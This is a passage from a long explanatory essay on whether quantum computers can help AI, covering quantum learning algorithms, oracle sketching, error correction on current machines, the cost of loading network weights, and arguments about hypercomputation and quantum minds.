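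HHL keeps its advantage over classical methods in principle. Solving suitable sparse equations, in which most entries of A are zero, is as hard as any problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently, so no classical method will match HHL on all of them unless classical computers can efficiently simulate quantum ones. But it is hard to find a practical learning task that has the right kind of matrix, data that can be loaded efficiently, and a short answer.

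### Quantum circuits that learn

Other researchers train quantum circuits much like neural networks. The circuit rotates its qubits by adjustable angles, the computer measures them many times, and a training program changes the angles to improve the average result.

If a single qubit is rotated by an angle θ and its readings are counted as +1 and −1, their average is cos θ. The program can find the slope of this average by measuring at θ + 90° and θ − 90° and halving the difference, which gives −sin θ. This takes two sets of measurements per angle, so a circuit with a billion angles would need two billion sets for one training step. Backpropagation, by contrast, finds all the slopes of an ordinary network with a few times the computation needed to run it once.

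The slopes can also be too small to measure. Suppose we rotate each of n qubits by its own angle and multiply their readings together. The average result is cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θ_n, and its slope with respect to the first angle is −sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θ_n. For random angles, the square of each factor averages 1/2, so the slope is typically about 2^(−n/2), or 3 × 10^-8 for 50 qubits. Distinguishing one such slope from zero takes about 10^15 runs, or 36 years at a million runs per second.

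We could measure only the first qubit instead. The average is then cos θ₁, and its slope doesn't shrink as we add qubits. But a calculator can also compute cos θ₁, so we don't need a quantum computer for this.

Useful circuits entangle their qubits and are far more complicated, but they may often face the same trade-off. In 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that the known ways to keep slopes large often confine the calculation to a small part of the possible states, which a classical computer can simulate, sometimes with help from data collected on a quantum device. There may be exceptions, and Zhao and colleagues say this is still actively debated. They add that some circuits have exponentially many bad solutions in which training can get stuck. Researchers have proved that quantum models can outperform classical ones on certain learning tasks, but mostly by building a quantum or code-breaking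 problem into the task.

Spiropulu and Neven reply that machine learning advances by trial and error. Nobody can fully explain why ordinary neural networks work so well, and quantum versions need tests on computers large enough for realistic data. Ordinary deep networks also suffered from vanishing slopes until engineers found better designs, which is a fair reason to keep experimenting. But the quantum version of the problem is harder to fix, because a quantum computer has to estimate a tiny slope from repeated measurements, while an ordinary computer can calculate it directly.

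### Quadratic gains in training

Grover's algorithm is too slow to train a neural network by searching through the possible settings of its weights. A network with 100 one-bit weights has about 10^30 possible settings, which Grover's algorithm could search in about 10^15 steps. With 1,000 weights, it would need about 10^150 steps. Ordinary training avoids this search by using gradients to adjust the weights.

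A related quantum method estimates averages to within an error of 1/100 in on the order of 100 steps, while an ordinary program needs about 10,000 random samples. This could help with calculations that need great precision. Neural network training, however, usually works with rough averages over batches of examples. For a batch of 1,000, a quadratic gain is at most about thirtyfold, and slower quantum steps would reduce it.

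Optimisation is more promising. According to Spiropulu and Neven, quantum computers can find equally good approximate solutions in quadratically fewer steps than classical computers for many types of problem, and in exponentially fewer for some. They cite Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a recent algorithm that turns certain optimisation problems into error-correction problems. They acknowledge that gains larger than quadratic are established only for very specific problems, and training a neural network is not known to be one of them.

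### Reading data without storing them

The strongest result for learning so far comes from an April 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues, including Neven and other researchers at Google and Caltech. They aimed to save memory rather than time. In their model, data arrive one random sample at a time, and the machine uses each sample to update its memory, then discards it.

Quantum oracle sketching is a method for building the operation that a quantum algorithm uses to query data. In the simplest case, each address x has a value f(x) of 0 or 1, and the operation must flip the sign of the amplitude at every address where f(x) is 1, as in Grover's algorithm. Flipping a sign means turning the amplitude's phase by 180°, and the method does this in small steps. Each time a sample with f(x) = 1 arrives, the machine turns the phase at that address by 180° × N/M, where N is the number of addresses and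 M is the number of samples.

With 4 addresses and 400 samples, each step turns the phase by 1.8 degrees. An address comes up about 100 times, for a total of 180 degrees. Chance makes the count vary by about 9, so the phase is typically off by 16 degrees. With 40,000 samples, the typical error is 1.6 degrees. A random error of δ radians changes the average result by about δ²/2, so making the phase error 10 times smaller makes the overall error 100 times smaller.

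This works because steps at different addresses don't disturb one another. Sketching needs about N samples to build a single use of the data, while random quantum operations in general would need about N², which would cancel the advantage.

An algorithm usually uses the data more than once. To keep the total error over Q uses to ε, each use can have an error of only ε/Q, so the total number of samples is proportional to N × Q²/ε. With a million addresses, 100 uses and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^11 samples, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the factor of Q².

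They also developed a way to extract a short answer by taking measurements that preserve the signs of the results and turning them into a small classical model. An ordinary computer can then use that model to classify new examples.

### What the 2026 proof covers

The main theorem concerns a classifier made of a single artificial neuron with D inputs. Each of N items has D features, such as the words in a film review, and a label, such as positive or negative. The sign of the neuron's weighted sum of the features gives the label.

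Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can apply this rule using about N samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. No classical machine with memory proportional to D^0.99 can do this for every data set the theorem covers. They proved similar results for solving linear equations and for dimension reduction, which here means finding the main direction in which the data vary. The classification theorem requires items with few non-zero features, a well-behaved matrix and new examples that are not too close to the boundary between the labels. For dimension reduction, the machine also needs a rough initial guess at the direction.

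The classical half of the proof is about how much a machine can remember. In the hard cases, each useful piece of information is spread over separate blocks of N samples, so the machine has to carry notes from one block to the next. A machine with S bits of memory that sees M samples carries at most about S × M/N bits across the boundaries. If solving the problem takes Q_C classical queries, this product must be at least about Q_C. Putting in the quantum machine's M = N × Q² gives

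S ≥ Q_C/Q²

up to constant factors. For one known problem, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N, so the classical machine needs an enormous memory. Zhao and colleagues then built that problem into the learning tasks.

The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about classical computers, so it would hold even if they turned out to be nearly as fast as quantum ones. But the hard data sets are specially constructed, so the theorem doesn't prove that film reviews or brain scans are hard for a classical machine with little memory.

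It also does not prove a speed-up over a classical machine with enough memory. The quantum and classical machines both need time roughly proportional to N, and Zhao and colleagues say the classical machine may be faster in practice because its gates are faster. They do prove a gain in time over classical machines with too little memory when the data keep changing but the underlying rule stays about the same, because those machines then need more samples than any fixed power of N.

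A learning problem has to be extremely large before its weights no longer fit in a data centre. An ordinary program can train the same classifier while storing about one number per feature. At four bytes per number, Colossus 2 could hold weights for about 2 × 10^16 features. If each item contained 1,000 features, covering every feature once would take at least 2 × 10^13 items, or about eight months at a million items per second.

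Supporters have a better case where instruments produce data faster than anyone can store them. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a coauthor's account of the paper, cites the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which generates petabytes per hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But a quantum computer would have to process the data as they arrive, and even one petabyte per hour is about 280 gigabytes per second.

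The post also claims that 300 logical qubits (reliable qubits made from many error-prone ones) could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, though this would take universe-scale data and processing time. The author acknowledges that the results don't yet imply immediate usefulness for large language models. The theorem covers only one neuron, while those models have many layers of neurons and billions of weights or more.

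### Tests and responses

Zhao and colleagues compared the memory used by their quantum method and by classical methods on film reviews, gene activity in blood cells, newsgroup posts and a set of chemical compounds for drug discovery. They report that their method needs fewer than 60 logical qubits, and that the classical methods they tested need 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers for the same performance.

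By their formula, the number of qubits the classifier needs grows slowly with the size of the data set. A set with 100,000 items, 100,000 features and at most 1,000 non-zero entries in any row or column takes 51 qubits and one ordinary number. With a thousand times as many items and features, it takes 71 qubits.

The group ran these tests on ordinary computers, not a quantum one, and relied on their proof that the quantum method would reach the same answers. The memory saved was modest in absolute terms. Even a million times 60 is 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each, which a phone can easily store.

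In the tests, every method could use as many samples as it needed. Zhao and colleagues say that a naive estimate from their theorems gives impractical sample counts, such as 10^8 passes through the data. For 100,000 items, that would be 10^13 samples to classify one new example, which would take about four months at a million samples per second. The actual number could be much lower, because a rough calculation is often enough to get the label right. They say that determining it will require simulations of the complete circuit.

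Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, found some support for that hope. He tested a version of the method on 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight mutated copies of each of four originals. The task was to match each sequence with another from the same original. In a simulation without hardware errors, 8,192 samples from the data's 16,288 short DNA segments were enough for 99 percent accuracy.

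The circuits were far too long for present machines. In a smaller test with nine qubits, Markidis combined repeated updates to the same address, which reduced 1,024 updates to 393. The circuit still needed 398,000 two-qubit gates, about 1,000 for each update. If one gate in a thousand failed, a run would contain about 400 errors. The original method's proven memory advantage also requires the qubits to keep their state while new data arrive. Markidis gave up that advantage by preparing the circuits in advance, which is how current quantum computers mostly run jobs.

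The philosopher Amit Hagar called the result a memory compression rather than a speed-up, and said it would be significant if it survives scrutiny. That seems right. The result is the best evidence that quantum computers could help with ordinary data, and it removes the need to store a huge data set in quantum memory. It may also restore a quantum advantage on some problems where classical algorithms had caught up, because a quantum computer that needs only polynomially fewer queries can still need exponentially less memory.

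### Two views of quantum AI

Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum computers to help AI partly by supplying training data. Models that predict how molecules behave learn from calculated examples, and classical calculations are often inaccurate when electrons influence one another strongly. A quantum computer could calculate better examples. Training data is also scarce for proteins attached to a membrane or another molecule, because their structures are hard to measure by magnetic resonance. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have used a quantum processor to work out geometric details of small organic molecules from the behaviour of their nuclear spins. Spiropulu and Neven hope to extend this to proteins.

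The paper's most extreme example is nuclear fusion. Laboratories can recreate the conditions inside the fuel for a billionth of a second or less, and by the paper's estimate, one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A quantum computer could simulate the conditions instead.

Some researchers also expect gains from quantum sensors. Measuring a quantum state destroys much of its information, but a quantum computer connected to the sensor could process the state before it is measured. In 2022, Google and several universities showed on a noisy quantum processor that this can exponentially reduce the number of examples needed to learn certain properties. Practical use would require sensors with entangled parts and a way to transfer their states to the computer.

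Orzel (2025), a physicist who writes for the public, takes nearly the opposite view in *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*. He advises readers to ignore anyone who says that quantum computing is the key to AI. He argues that quantum computers can run any ordinary program, but so can much simpler systems, such as a bag of pennies flipped according to the right rules. Quantum computers save steps only on problems with a suitable structure. Today's AI is limited by the huge number of steps needed to process its data, and a small number of slow qubits won't obviously help. Orzel accepts that neural networks and quantum mechanics both rely on linear algebra, but says it isn't clear that AI uses the kind for which quantum computers need fewer steps.

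The 2026 paper came after Orzel wrote and is a partial answer to him, because it concerns ordinary data and a standard learning task. His main point still holds, since the paper doesn't show that a quantum computer can run or train a large neural network faster.

Spiropulu and Neven argue more generally that information always takes a physical form, so physics determines which operations a computer can perform, and that the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations available. They predict that this will happen by AI's hundredth birthday, in the 2050s if we count from the field's founding workshop in 1956. But an AI with access to these operations may not use them for most of its work, because neural networks mostly multiply inputs by stored weights, and qubits offer no advantage for that.

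The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Orzel objects to the idea that quantum computers will make AI itself work better, while Spiropulu and Neven define Quantum AI as AI with access to quantum computing. A chatbot that ran on silicon and sent an occasional chemistry problem to a quantum processor would meet their definition. It could be very useful to chemists, but its thinking would still run on silicon.

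## The speed and size of an error-corrected quantum computer

Most quantum algorithms that could outperform an ordinary computer need qubits that almost never fail. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates. Multiplying the two gives about 10^12 chances for an error. Two-qubit gates on today's leading processors typically fail about once in a thousand uses, so error correction has to reduce the error rate about a billionfold.

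### Finding errors without reading the qubits

A qubit can fail in two basic ways. A bit flip exchanges 0 and 1. A phase flip reverses the sign of one amplitude, which spoils the cancellation that quantum algorithms depend on. Heat, stray fields and slightly wrong control pulses cause both. A qubit can also leak into a state that is neither 0 nor 1.

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow copying an unknown state, and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. But a quantum computer can spread one qubit over three, so that the amplitude of 0 belongs to 000 and the amplitude of 1 belongs to 111. It then checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third do. Both 000 and 111 pass both checks, so the results reveal nothing about the amplitudes. Both checks fail if the middle qubit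 flips, and only one fails if an outer qubit flips, so the computer can find and undo a single flip. It can't correct two or more flips, but if each qubit flips with a probability of 1 percent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent.

The surface code also detects phase flips. It arranges d × d data qubits in a square grid, with d² − 1 measuring qubits between them. About half of these check their neighbours for bit flips and the rest check for phase flips. An ordinary program called a decoder works out the most likely errors from the pattern of failed checks.

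The number d is the code distance, the length of the shortest chain of errors that can cross the grid and change the logical qubit without failing a check. The decoder usually guesses right unless errors fill more than half of such a chain, which takes four errors when d is 7. The logical error rate is therefore roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. If p is half the threshold, increasing d by two halves the logical error rate. Above the threshold, extra qubits add errors faster than the code removes them, and *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding as self-defeating. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put the threshold between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent per gate.

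### How many qubits one logical qubit takes

Google's Willow chip was the first to show clearly that larger surface codes make fewer errors. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes the chip's distance-7 code, which used 49 data qubits, 48 measuring qubits and four more to remove leakage. Its error rate was 0.143 percent per cycle of checks, and each cycle took 1.1 microseconds. Each increase of two in distance divided the error rate by 2.14.

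To get the error rate from 0.143 percent to below one in a million, we divide by 2.14 ten times, which gives 7 × 10^-7. The distance is then 7 + 20 = 27, and the logical qubit takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, the same as Google's projection. For one error in a trillion, the same calculation gives a distance of 63.

Quantinuum, which uses ions (charged atoms) as qubits, has since reported much larger gains. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) ran the colour code on the company's 98-qubit Helios machine. At distance 7, this code needs 37 data qubits, arranged in a triangle, and 36 more for the checks. The error rate was about 5 in a million per round of checks, and each increase of two in distance reduced it by a factor of about 12.

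The table extends these results to larger codes. The second row covers the case where Google halves its physical error rates, which would double the reduction per step.

| Starting point | Reduction per step | Physical qubits for one error in a million | Physical qubits for one error in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow, 2024 | 2.14 | 1,457 | 7,937 |
| Willow with half the physical errors | 4.28 | 449 | 2,177 |
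| Helios, 2026 | 12 | 121 | 661 |

Better qubits therefore reduce the number needed by far more than they seem to. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports an even lower company projection of about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, or about 300 physical qubits per logical qubit. Quantinuum's count of 37 qubits for the distance-7 code leaves out the 36 used for checks, so a similar omission may explain much of the difference.

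The Helios figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. The extrapolation also assumes that errors stay mostly independent. On one of Google's chips, a simpler code that catches only one kind of flip stopped improving at an error rate of about 10^-10. Roughly once an hour, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. Google's *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (November 2026) traced another correlated error to qubits heating into a higher state. A redesigned circuit cut the resulting errors a hundredfold, after which bursts from ionising radiation set the limit. Unless engineers can prevent or contain such bursts, superconducting chips cannot reach the last column of the table, however many qubits they have.

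### Machines at the end of 2026

Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Google's best error rate in comparable tests is now 0.0772 percent per round, still about 150 times the rate on Helios. Helios can move its ions, so any two can interact directly, and laser pulses make leaked qubits usable again. But Helios is slow, apparently taking about five milliseconds per round, in which time Willow could run several thousand rounds. That estimate follows from the speed of Helios's decoders, which took up to about half a millisecond per round, ten times faster than the machine produces the data, according to Lavasani and colleagues.

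These results concern memory, but a computer also has to operate on its logical qubits. Lavasani and colleagues measured an error rate of 7 in 100,000 for each random two-qubit operation at distance 5, compared with 95 in 100,000 without encoding. They used only Clifford operations, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Most designs need specially prepared qubits called magic states to go beyond this set. The remaining steps that Lavasani and colleagues list include making these states below the threshold and decoding during the calculation instead of afterwards.

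Making magic states may take up most of a quantum computer's capacity. ETN's *Google kehittää kevyempää virheenkorjausta kvanttilaskentaan*, a Finnish news report, cites earlier estimates of up to 95 percent. In October 2026 Google published a method that cut the states' error rate about fortyfold on its Willow chip, to about one in 10,000. Google has not yet shown how many qubits this would save in a practical machine.

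*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that a surface code's error rate fell as the code distance increased on IBM's Nighthawk r2, a chip outside users can access over the internet. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code on Helios that stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits, with about 5 errors per 100,000 rounds for each logical qubit. Neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in beams of light, have the most qubits. In 2025, a Harvard-led team ran error-corrected circuits on up to 448 atoms, and a Caltech group trapped 6,100 but did not compute with them.

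Proctor and colleagues tested several machines with the same random circuits, so their figures are easier to compare than the companies' own. They counted each single-qubit rotation as one operation and each two-qubit gate as two, and required the average circuit to keep at least 61 percent of its ideal signal.

| Machine | Operations in the largest successful circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
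| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error-corrected qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to factor a 2,048-bit number in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |

The error-corrected version of Helios did worse than the uncorrected one because a simple code adds many operations and removes few errors. But uncorrected qubits have little room to improve. Proctor and colleagues estimate that such qubits can run at most about 1/(2ε) operations, where ε is the error rate, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would allow only about 5,000 operations. The researchers would be surprised to see uncorrected qubits run many more than 10,000.

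### Planned machines

IBM (2026) says Nighthawk r2 runs more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits and delivers up to 100,000 results per second. The score of 204 in the table comes from another IBM chip and a different test, so the figures don't conflict. IBM plans a successor with 520 usable qubits and, in 2027, a 1,040-qubit system that links two of them. So far, its links between chips transfer a quantum state with 99.3 percent fidelity, and the company wants 99.9 percent.

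IBM plans to have Starling, a machine with about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. Quantinuum expects its error-corrected machine, Apollo, by the same year. Google announced in 2021 that it aimed to build a useful error-corrected computer within the decade. QuEra, a neutral-atom company, published a roadmap in 2024 that set a target of 100 logical qubits for 2026.

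Starling would be useful for some problems if it works as planned. The *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that early practical uses, such as certain simulations of quantum systems, will take between a million and a billion operations, and that broad uses in chemistry, code-breaking and optimisation will take between a billion and a trillion. Proctor and colleagues calculate that progress would have to be four times faster than the past trend to meet roadmaps for major scientific results in the early 2030s. They note that the past trend describes qubits without error correction, and that error correction could allow much faster growth.

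### Topological qubits

The qubits in these plans need constant checking for errors. In 2008 de Garis expected topological qubits, which resist noise by design, to make quantum computers practical "soon". Microsoft has pursued them for about two decades. Its devices use a thin semiconductor wire in contact with a superconductor. In theory, the right magnetic field should produce a state called a Majorana mode at each end of the wire. Together, the two modes store information in whether the wire holds an even or odd number of electrons. Noise at one end can't change that information, because neither end holds it alone.

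Physicists disagree about whether anyone has made Majorana modes. In 2018 a Delft group working with Microsoft reported strong evidence for them in *Nature*, but retracted the paper in 2021 after other physicists found problems with its selection of data. In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip designed to hold eight topological qubits, and said the design could grow to a million. The accompanying *Nature* paper showed that the company could measure whether the number of electrons was even or odd. The journal's editors noted in the published review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes.

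The physicist Henry Legg argued that Microsoft's test for the topological state could give different results for the same device, depending on the range of data analysed. Microsoft's researchers rejected his criticism, and the American defence research agency DARPA chose the company for the final phase of a programme on useful quantum computers. Later in 2025 Microsoft reported on the two measurements its qubit needs. The result of one lasted about 12 milliseconds, but the result of the other lasted only about 15 microseconds, and a working topological qubit should protect both. Willow's ordinary qubits, by comparison, keep their energy for 68 microseconds on average.

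Even good Majorana qubits would need magic states, because they protect only Clifford operations. De Garis was partly right, since the surface and colour codes are also topological. They spread information over a grid so that no local error can change it. But this protection comes from repeated checks on many ordinary qubits, so it requires far more resources than he expected.

### Power and cooling

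IT-Online's *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* (2026) reports that IBM connected two refrigerated modules and cooled them below 15 millikelvin in under five days. Real refrigerators use far more power than the ideal minimum. A typical cooler for the warmer, 4-kelvin stage draws about 11 kilowatts to remove 1.5 watts of heat, roughly 100 times that minimum. The qubits produce very little heat, so nearly all the power goes to refrigeration and control electronics.

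Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor of 2019 drew about 25 kilowatts in all, or nearly 500 watts per qubit. Larger machines should use less power per qubit because many qubits can share a refrigerator. In 2023 Edward Parker and Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation estimated that a superconducting machine with 20 million qubits would draw 125 megawatts, or 6.25 watts per qubit. At that rate, a million-qubit machine would draw about 6 megawatts, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's power. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories thinks that a scaled-up Helios could do useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits. The power demand is therefore manageable for factoring or chemistry.

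Ion and neutral-atom machines don't need refrigerators that reach millikelvin temperatures, because lasers cool the atoms directly. They use most of their power for lasers, vacuum pumps and electronics. But an ion machine takes a few milliseconds for each round of error correction, so it has to run much longer than a superconducting machine for the same calculation, and the extra running time can use up the energy it saves on cooling.

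### Speed compared with an ordinary chip

*Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report on an American government workshop, says quantum operations are unlikely to become faster than classical ones. Any quantum advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated how many fewer a quantum computer would have to need. They compared a chip like Nvidia's 2020 A100 with an imagined quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes 10 microseconds per logical operation.

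Their quantum computer performs only 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second. Each multiplication takes 200 steps, or 2 milliseconds. A multiplier needs 50 logical qubits for its numbers and the equivalent of about 424 more to make magic states, so only 21 multipliers fit in the machine, and 21 ÷ 0.002 = 10,500. A special-purpose chip the size of an A100 would perform 550 trillion multiplications per second, about 50 billion times as many.

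A quadratic speed-up such as Grover's reduces N² uses of a function to N. If each multiplication takes a time t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the chip, and the function needs M multiplications, the quantum computer wins when

N × M × t_q < N² × M × t_c

which means that N must exceed t_q/t_c, or 5 × 10^10. In a million seconds, slightly under two weeks, the quantum computer performs only about 10^10 multiplications. That allows a fifth of a multiplication per use. With one full multiplication per use, it would break even after about 58 days, and most useful functions need thousands or more. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications per use within the million seconds, and a quartic one 2.8 million.

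Newer work changes some of these assumptions. A distance-27 surface code usually repeats its checks about 27 times for each operation, which would take 30 microseconds at Willow's cycle time, rather than the assumed 10. However, magic states may come to take up much less space. If they took up none, 200 multipliers would fit instead of 21, and the allowance would rise from a fifth of a multiplication to 18. If logical operations also took only one microsecond, the allowance would rise to about 1,800.

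Hoefler and colleagues said that their conclusions would survive hardware advances of several orders of magnitude. That seems too strong, because the allowance grows with the square of the quantum computer's speed, so a hundredfold gain raises it ten thousandfold. But they also compared the quantum computer with only one classical chip, an A100. Against 1,000 A100s, the allowance of 1,800 falls back to about two, and Colossus 2 has the computing power of more than a million H100s, which are faster than A100s. A quadratic speed-up is therefore still unlikely to help with anything that ordinary chips can do in parallel.

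Better algorithms are a more promising solution. Hoefler and colleagues recommend looking for speed-ups larger than quadratic. The optimisation methods that Spiropulu and Neven cite offer such speed-ups, but none is known to speed up neural network training.

### Loading a trillion weights

A quantum computer running a neural network must also load the network's weights, and Hoefler and colleagues found that data transfer is another severe limit. If each of the 10,000 logical qubits takes in one bit every 10 microseconds, the quantum computer receives a gigabit per second. The ordinary chip receives 10,000 times as much.

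Suppose a quantum computer handles one weight per logical operation and one operation per microsecond, which is optimistic compared with the 30 microseconds for a distance-27 code on Willow. To load a network with a trillion weights, it steps through all the addresses and writes each weight into the part of the superposition that holds the matching address. This takes 10^12 × 10^-6 = 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, and makes the weights available for one step of the algorithm. An algorithm that uses them 100 times would run for more than three years. With one weight for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a single use would take 3 to 32 years. By comparison, thirteen H100s can hold a trillion 8-bit weights and read them all in about 0.024 seconds.

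Extra qubits can shorten the time it takes to look up a weight. If the computer fetches a million weights in each step, it needs a million steps instead of a trillion. It can then select the right weight with about 20 layers of swaps. For one-bit weights, this takes about a million extra logical qubits. A full quantum memory (QRAM) would be faster still, using a branching tree of about a trillion switches to route each request to the right weight. The tree has 40 levels, because 2^40 is about a trillion, so a request could travel down and back in roughly 100 microseconds.

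The next table assumes 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit and RAND's figure of 6.25 watts per physical qubit. The first row allows about 100 logical qubits for the address and working space.

| Method | Logical qubits | Time for one use of the weights | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time | about 100 | 11.6 days | 0.6 megawatts |
| A million at a time | 1 million | about 1 second | 6 gigawatts |
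| Full quantum memory | 1 trillion | about 0.1 milliseconds | 6 million gigawatts |
| Thirteen H100s | none | 0.024 seconds | 9 kilowatts |

Loading a million weights at a time would draw more than six times the power of Colossus 2 and still be slower than the thirteen H100s. The full quantum memory would need well over a thousand times the world's electricity supply. The rows do not describe identical work, because an ordinary computer can't read its weights in superposition. Still, the ordinary chips are far more practical unless the algorithm gains a very large advantage from superposition.

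The best hope for quantum memory is that it may not need full error correction. In 2021 Connor Hann and colleagues showed that, in one tree design, the chance of a failed request grows roughly with the square of the number of levels instead of with the number of switches. Ignoring constant factors, 40 levels and an error rate of one in a thousand give about 1,600 × 0.001 = 1.6, so nearly every request would fail. At an error rate of one in a million, about 0.2 percent would fail. Using switches that good without error correction would reduce the memory to about a trillion physical qubits, but these would still draw about 6,000 gigawatts at RAND's figure. Hoefler and colleagues, however, assume that a large quantum memory will need error correction.

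Xataka's *IBM prepara Kookaburra* describes an integrated quantum memory in IBM's planned Kookaburra chip. This memory keeps a few logical qubits safe between operations, but it doesn't give the computer quick access to a large table of ordinary data.

A quantum computer doesn't need to load data that it can calculate from a short formula, as it often can for the forces between electrons in a molecule. This is why Hoefler and colleagues recommend quantum computers for large calculations on small amounts of data, above all in chemistry and materials science. Nobody knows a short formula for the weights of a trained neural network, so a quantum computer would have to load them.

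## Whether a mind needs quantum physics

A quantum computer would be a slow and expensive way to run a trained neural network, but that would matter less if it could do something that no ordinary computer can. Some writers have hoped that quantum computers could solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve however long it ran, an ability theorists call hypercomputation. Others think that consciousness depends on quantum processes in the brain, and that a mind running on ordinary chips would therefore feel nothing.

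### Problems that no computer can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. With enough time, it can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can. Turing also proved that it cannot solve some clearly stated problems. One is the halting problem, the task of finding a general method for telling whether any given program will stop or run forever.

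To see why no such method exists, suppose that a program H always makes the right prediction. We can then write a program D that uses H to predict whether a given program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When we give D its own text, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H's prediction is wrong.

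A quantum computer can't solve any problem that a Turing machine can't, because a Turing machine can simulate it by storing the 2^N amplitudes of N qubits and updating them at each step. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the memory of Colossus 2 could hold the state of 52 qubits, and each further qubit doubles the memory needed. The simulation soon becomes hopelessly slow, but a Turing machine has unlimited time and tape. Quantum computers may still solve some problems far faster.

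Some people hope that quantum physics would let a mind compute things ordinary computers can't, partly because an amplitude can take infinitely many values. In theory, a single qubit could therefore hold an endless string of digits, including the answers to the halting problem. But each measurement yields only one bit. Estimating to ten decimal places the probability of reading a 1 could take 2.5 × 10^19 measurements, each on a freshly prepared qubit. At a million measurements per second, that would take about 800,000 years. Someone would also have to set the amplitude that precisely.

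### The 2024 argument against quantum superintelligence

In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, published in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue that quantum computers won't lead to superintelligence. The paper starts from the common view that superintelligence will come from growing computing power. Some writers expect quantum computers to pass the limits of ordinary machines, but physics and mathematics suggest that the same limits apply to every machine, so quantum computers can't produce superintelligence by passing them.

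The premise about physics is widely accepted, though nobody can prove it mathematically. Proposals for hypercomputers need something like infinite precision, infinitely many steps in a finite time, or travel into the past. Grabowska and Gunia point out that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, which rules out infinite precision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, however, unless superintelligence requires hypercomputation. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and humans can't solve the halting problem either. For example, a short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to find out whether it would ever stop, and still don't know. A machine could do far better than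 people at science, business or chess while sharing this limitation.

Grabowska and Gunia themselves list "speed superintelligence", one of Bostrom's categories, which means a system that does what a human intellect does but much faster. Such a system needs only more ordinary computation. Their argument would also rule out superintelligence on silicon, which has the same limit, so it can't be a reason to prefer one kind of hardware to another.

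Some problems are solvable in principle but seem to take exponentially many steps. Theorists suspect that quantum computers can't efficiently solve NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose answers are easy to check. But this suspected limit concerns the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is at least as hard in general, yet ordinary software solves many practical cases quickly. Grabowska and Gunia also note that people usually settle for a good enough answer.

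In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Researchers have found quadratic quantum speed-ups for choosing actions, but the program still has to wait for the result of each action. If a robot takes 0.1 seconds to choose a movement and one second to perform it, even instant choices would save only about 9 percent of its time. Simulated practice avoids that wait, but ordinary chips can run many simulations at once.

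They also consider programs that reason with probabilities, which might seem to suit qubits. Exact reasoning in a large network of linked probabilities is one of the hard problems, and quantum computers aren't expected to make it easy. Finally, they find no evidence that existing AI algorithms are close to general intelligence. That 2024 judgement needs revising given what AI systems have since learned to do, but this progress came on ordinary chips.

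As evidence against a quantum mind, Grabowska and Gunia cite Aaronson's observation that people are not especially good at the tasks where quantum computers excel, such as factoring. If the brain were a useful quantum computer, we might expect some sign of that ability. Some newer theories propose quantum effects that produce experience without improving calculation, and this observation doesn't rule them out.

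### Penrose and Hameroff's theory

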